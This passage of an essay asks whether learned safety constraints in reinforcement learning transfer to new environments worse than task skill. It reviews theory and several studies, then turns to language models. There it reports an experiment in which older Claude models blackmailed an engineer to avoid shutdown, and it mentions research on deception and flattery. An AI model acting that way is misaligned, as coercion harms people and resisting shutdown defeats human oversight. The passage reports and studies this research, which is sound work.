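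The strongest theoretical reason comes from what optimization does to a policy. At the best policy that uses its whole budget, no small change to the network's weights can raise the reward without also raising the cost. If a small error then changes the policy's behaviour, the changes in reward and cost are linked:

$$\Delta J_r \approx \lambda\,\Delta J_c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the value at which the Lagrange multiplier settles. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an error that adds 10 unsafe steps also adds about 4 units of reward. Any small error that pushes this policy over budget therefore makes it look better at its task.

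Errors also reduce reward by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the error. The error that adds 10 unsafe steps gains 4 units of reward. Suppose it also loses 0.5, so the reward rises by 3.5. An error ten times as large adds about 100 unsafe steps, gains 40 units and loses 50, so the reward falls by 10. Mild disturbances can thus raise both reward and cost, while severe ones raise cost and lower reward.

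The same reasoning applies when the best policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The policy is then at a peak of reward, so small errors in any direction barely reduce its reward. But training hasn't brought it to a minimum of constraint cost, so that cost can still rise in proportion to the error.

This argument covers errors in the policy's behaviour, such as those caused by a biased sensor. It is less useful for changes in the machine or the ground, which can reduce the reward directly. For example, weak motors slow a robot down even if it picks the best possible actions. Trained networks are also only roughly optimal, so the relationship is at best approximate.

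A policy can also often recover from a task mistake. A robot that drives past a goal can turn back and reach it a second later, losing little reward. If it drives into a hazard, turning back limits the damage, but the unsafe steps already taken still count against the constraint.

Training also gives a policy little feedback about hazards it already avoids. If the policy relies on a wrong cue to detect them, the error can go unnoticed until the cue fails, and even then the agent steers as skilfully as before.

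### Why they might carry over just as well

Many changes damage both task skill and constraint satisfaction because both depend on control of the machine. A walker that trips stops making progress, and its flailing joints may exceed their speed limit. When Mankowitz and colleagues altered their simulated machines but kept the policy fixed, reward fell and constraint overshoot rose together. They recommend protecting only the constraint when the designer expects changes to affect it much more than the reward. They thus treat the asymmetry as specific to each task, and the designer has to judge it case by case.

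Caution can also help with the task. On the real race car, the policies that drove more slowly stayed within budget and lost less reward, because they didn't overshoot the target.

Some constraints are also simpler than the tasks they accompany. A wheeled robot can satisfy its safety constraints in almost any building by standing still in a safe place, but no single action will get it to the goal in every building. A drone in flight or an insulin controller lacks this fallback, because doing nothing can be dangerous.

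The multi-robot controller that Guo and colleagues designed is a good example of a simple constraint. Two robots must stay apart by a fixed safety distance plus a margin of

$$d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d_0$ is a constant, $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other and $a$ is their combined braking strength. If they close at 2 m/s and each can brake at 2 m/s², the second term is 0.5 m. Each robot applies this rule to its nearest neighbours, so the rule is the same for 3 robots as for 21. Finding a route through a crowd has no such formula, and Guo and colleagues had to train a network to do it.

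Up to 2% of agents still broke the rule during training, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the gaps between control steps, the limit on how many neighbours each robot considers, and incomplete sensing. Even so, safety carried over to crowded maps better than it did with methods that had to learn it. Learned constraints may therefore transfer poorly because of how policies learn them, rather than because constraints are inherently fragile.

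### What the studies show

Each study in the next table has some information on both task performance and safety, but none was designed to test the strong claim.

| Study and change | Task performance | Safety | Bearing on the strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: false readings in Car-Run | Reward rose 11% | Cost rose from 0.2 to 184.1 | For, but an attack chose the errors |
| Fan and colleagues: false readings in driving | Reward fell 4% | Cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 | For, but an attack chose the errors |
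| *Understanding RL Vision*: invisible buzzsaws | Other failures stayed below 0.5% | Buzzsaw failures rose from 0.37% to 32.20% | For, but only the hazard changed |
| Langosco and colleagues: moved coins | Agents generally missed the coin | Agents still got through the levels | Against, but only the goal changed |
| Kim and colleagues: outdoor walking | The robot walked for about 25 minutes | Three measured costs stayed within their limits | Against, but training left slack on purpose |
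| As and colleagues: domain randomization on a real car | Lost some reward by overshooting the target | Went far over budget | Unclear, since both got worse |
| Mankowitz and colleagues: altered machines | Reward fell | Overshoot rose | Unclear, since both got worse |
| Kwon and colleagues: new patients | The reward mostly measures the same thing as the cost | Time in the healthy range fell about 10 points | Cannot tell |
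| Kenton and colleagues: new gridworld maps | Agents solved fewer maps | Agents entered lava | Unclear, since both got worse |

The clearest evidence for the claim comes from changes that target safety, while the clearest failure of task skill comes from a change that targets the goal. Attacks that raise the best policy's reward necessarily push it over budget, and making buzzsaws invisible naturally causes more collisions with them. These results establish the weak claim and help explain it, but they don't show how a typical change would affect constraints and task skill.

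Liu and colleagues' tests with random errors come closer to a fair sample, because nobody chose those errors to cause harm. The errors pushed the cost over budget in four of six tasks. To test the strong claim with this result, an experimenter would have to compare the increase in cost with the change in reward under the same errors, and correct for how close each policy was to its budget.

#### Whether protecting one ability protects the other

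The averages from Mankowitz and colleagues don't show whether constraints carry over less reliably than task skill, because they cover only altered machines. Calculating how much reward and safety each policy lost would require matching figures for the unaltered machines.

Their comparison of training methods suggests that task skill and constraint satisfaction depend partly on different things. Making only the reward robust hardly improved safety, but making only the constraint robust also raised the average reward on the altered machines, by 11 points for one algorithm and 75 for the other. If this holds up, protecting the constraint also gives the task some protection, but not the reverse. But the reported spreads in reward are about 70 to 90 points, so the gain in reward may be due to chance.

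#### What agents do when they fail

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton and colleagues counted successes and catastrophes separately. Each small map had one goal cell and one lava cell. An episode ended when the agent reached either cell or after 50 steps, and running out of time counted as an acceptable failure. On new maps, agents that missed the goal often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time.

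In one version of the task, the agents saw the whole map, while in another they saw only the 3 by 3 area around them and uncovered the rest by moving. Agents that saw the whole map solved more of the new maps but entered the lava about as often. Every episode ended in success, in lava or by running out of time, so the extra successes must have come mainly from episodes that would otherwise have run out of time.

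A likely explanation is that the wider view helped agents find the goal but gave them no new information about the neighbouring cells, which they could see in both versions. The agents had the information they needed to avoid the lava but sometimes didn't use it correctly. More information therefore improved their skill but not their safety, which fits the strong claim.

The experiment is still not a fair test. An agent that enters the lava can no longer reach the goal, so the two measures overlap. The reward also gave 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, so the result is unrelated to a budget that leaves no slack.

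Safety can also improve while skill gets worse. One of the defences, the blocking classifier, reduced catastrophes, but when agents trained on more than 100 maps, those that used it solved fewer new maps than ordinary agents did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier was too cautious and blocked harmless moves.

#### When success includes safety

Overlapping measures are a larger problem in the multi-robot tests by Guo and colleagues, because the success rate counts only robots that also stayed safe. A method whose robots collide more often gets a lower success rate, even if they are just as good at finding their goals.

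The results for one of their flat maps show how misleading this can be. With simple goal-seeking, 32.2% of agents stayed safe and 32.2% succeeded. Nearly every agent that stayed safe also reached its goal, so the low success rate does not necessarily show a lack of skill. When Guo and colleagues added the safety controller without the learned planner, 97.6% of agents stayed safe but only 49.2% succeeded, so about half of the safe agents never reached their goals. Adding the planner raised the success rate to 87.3%.

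Dividing the success rate by the safety rate partly separates task skill from safety. The result is about 100% for goal-seeking alone, 50% with the controller and 87% for the full method. But the agents that stayed safe without a controller probably had the easiest routes, which makes goal-seeking look better than it is. A fair test would also count agents that reached their goals after a collision. Without that count, we can't tell whether a lower success rate on crowded maps means the robots navigated worse or only collided more.

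These studies give good evidence that task performance is an unreliable guide to safety in a new environment. They don't settle whether constraints carry over less reliably than task skill. The theory gives a reason to expect small errors in behaviour to affect cost more than reward, but the experiments with large changes mostly show both getting worse.

### Language models

Researchers have debated a similar question about language models. Developers usually train these to follow rules and values that should also apply in unfamiliar conversations and tasks, rather than to keep a running cost under a budget. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well such training carries over by placing older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about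 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the test didn't improve the results of separate audits. A dataset in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the data and did best on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

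This work doesn't compare the transfer of values with the transfer of skill. A simpler explanation for the original misconduct is that nearly all of the model's safety training was ordinary chat, while the test required it to act on its own using tools. Other evidence is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often generalizes poorly. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

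The general claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment comes from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which elaborates on a point in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* from the same year. Soares argues that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its designers intended. He was making a prediction about systems far more general than those of 2022, and he wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against it. Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, summarizes the optimistic argument that a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can guide an AI in a wide range of situations. Pessimists question whether training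 produces such a motivation. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.
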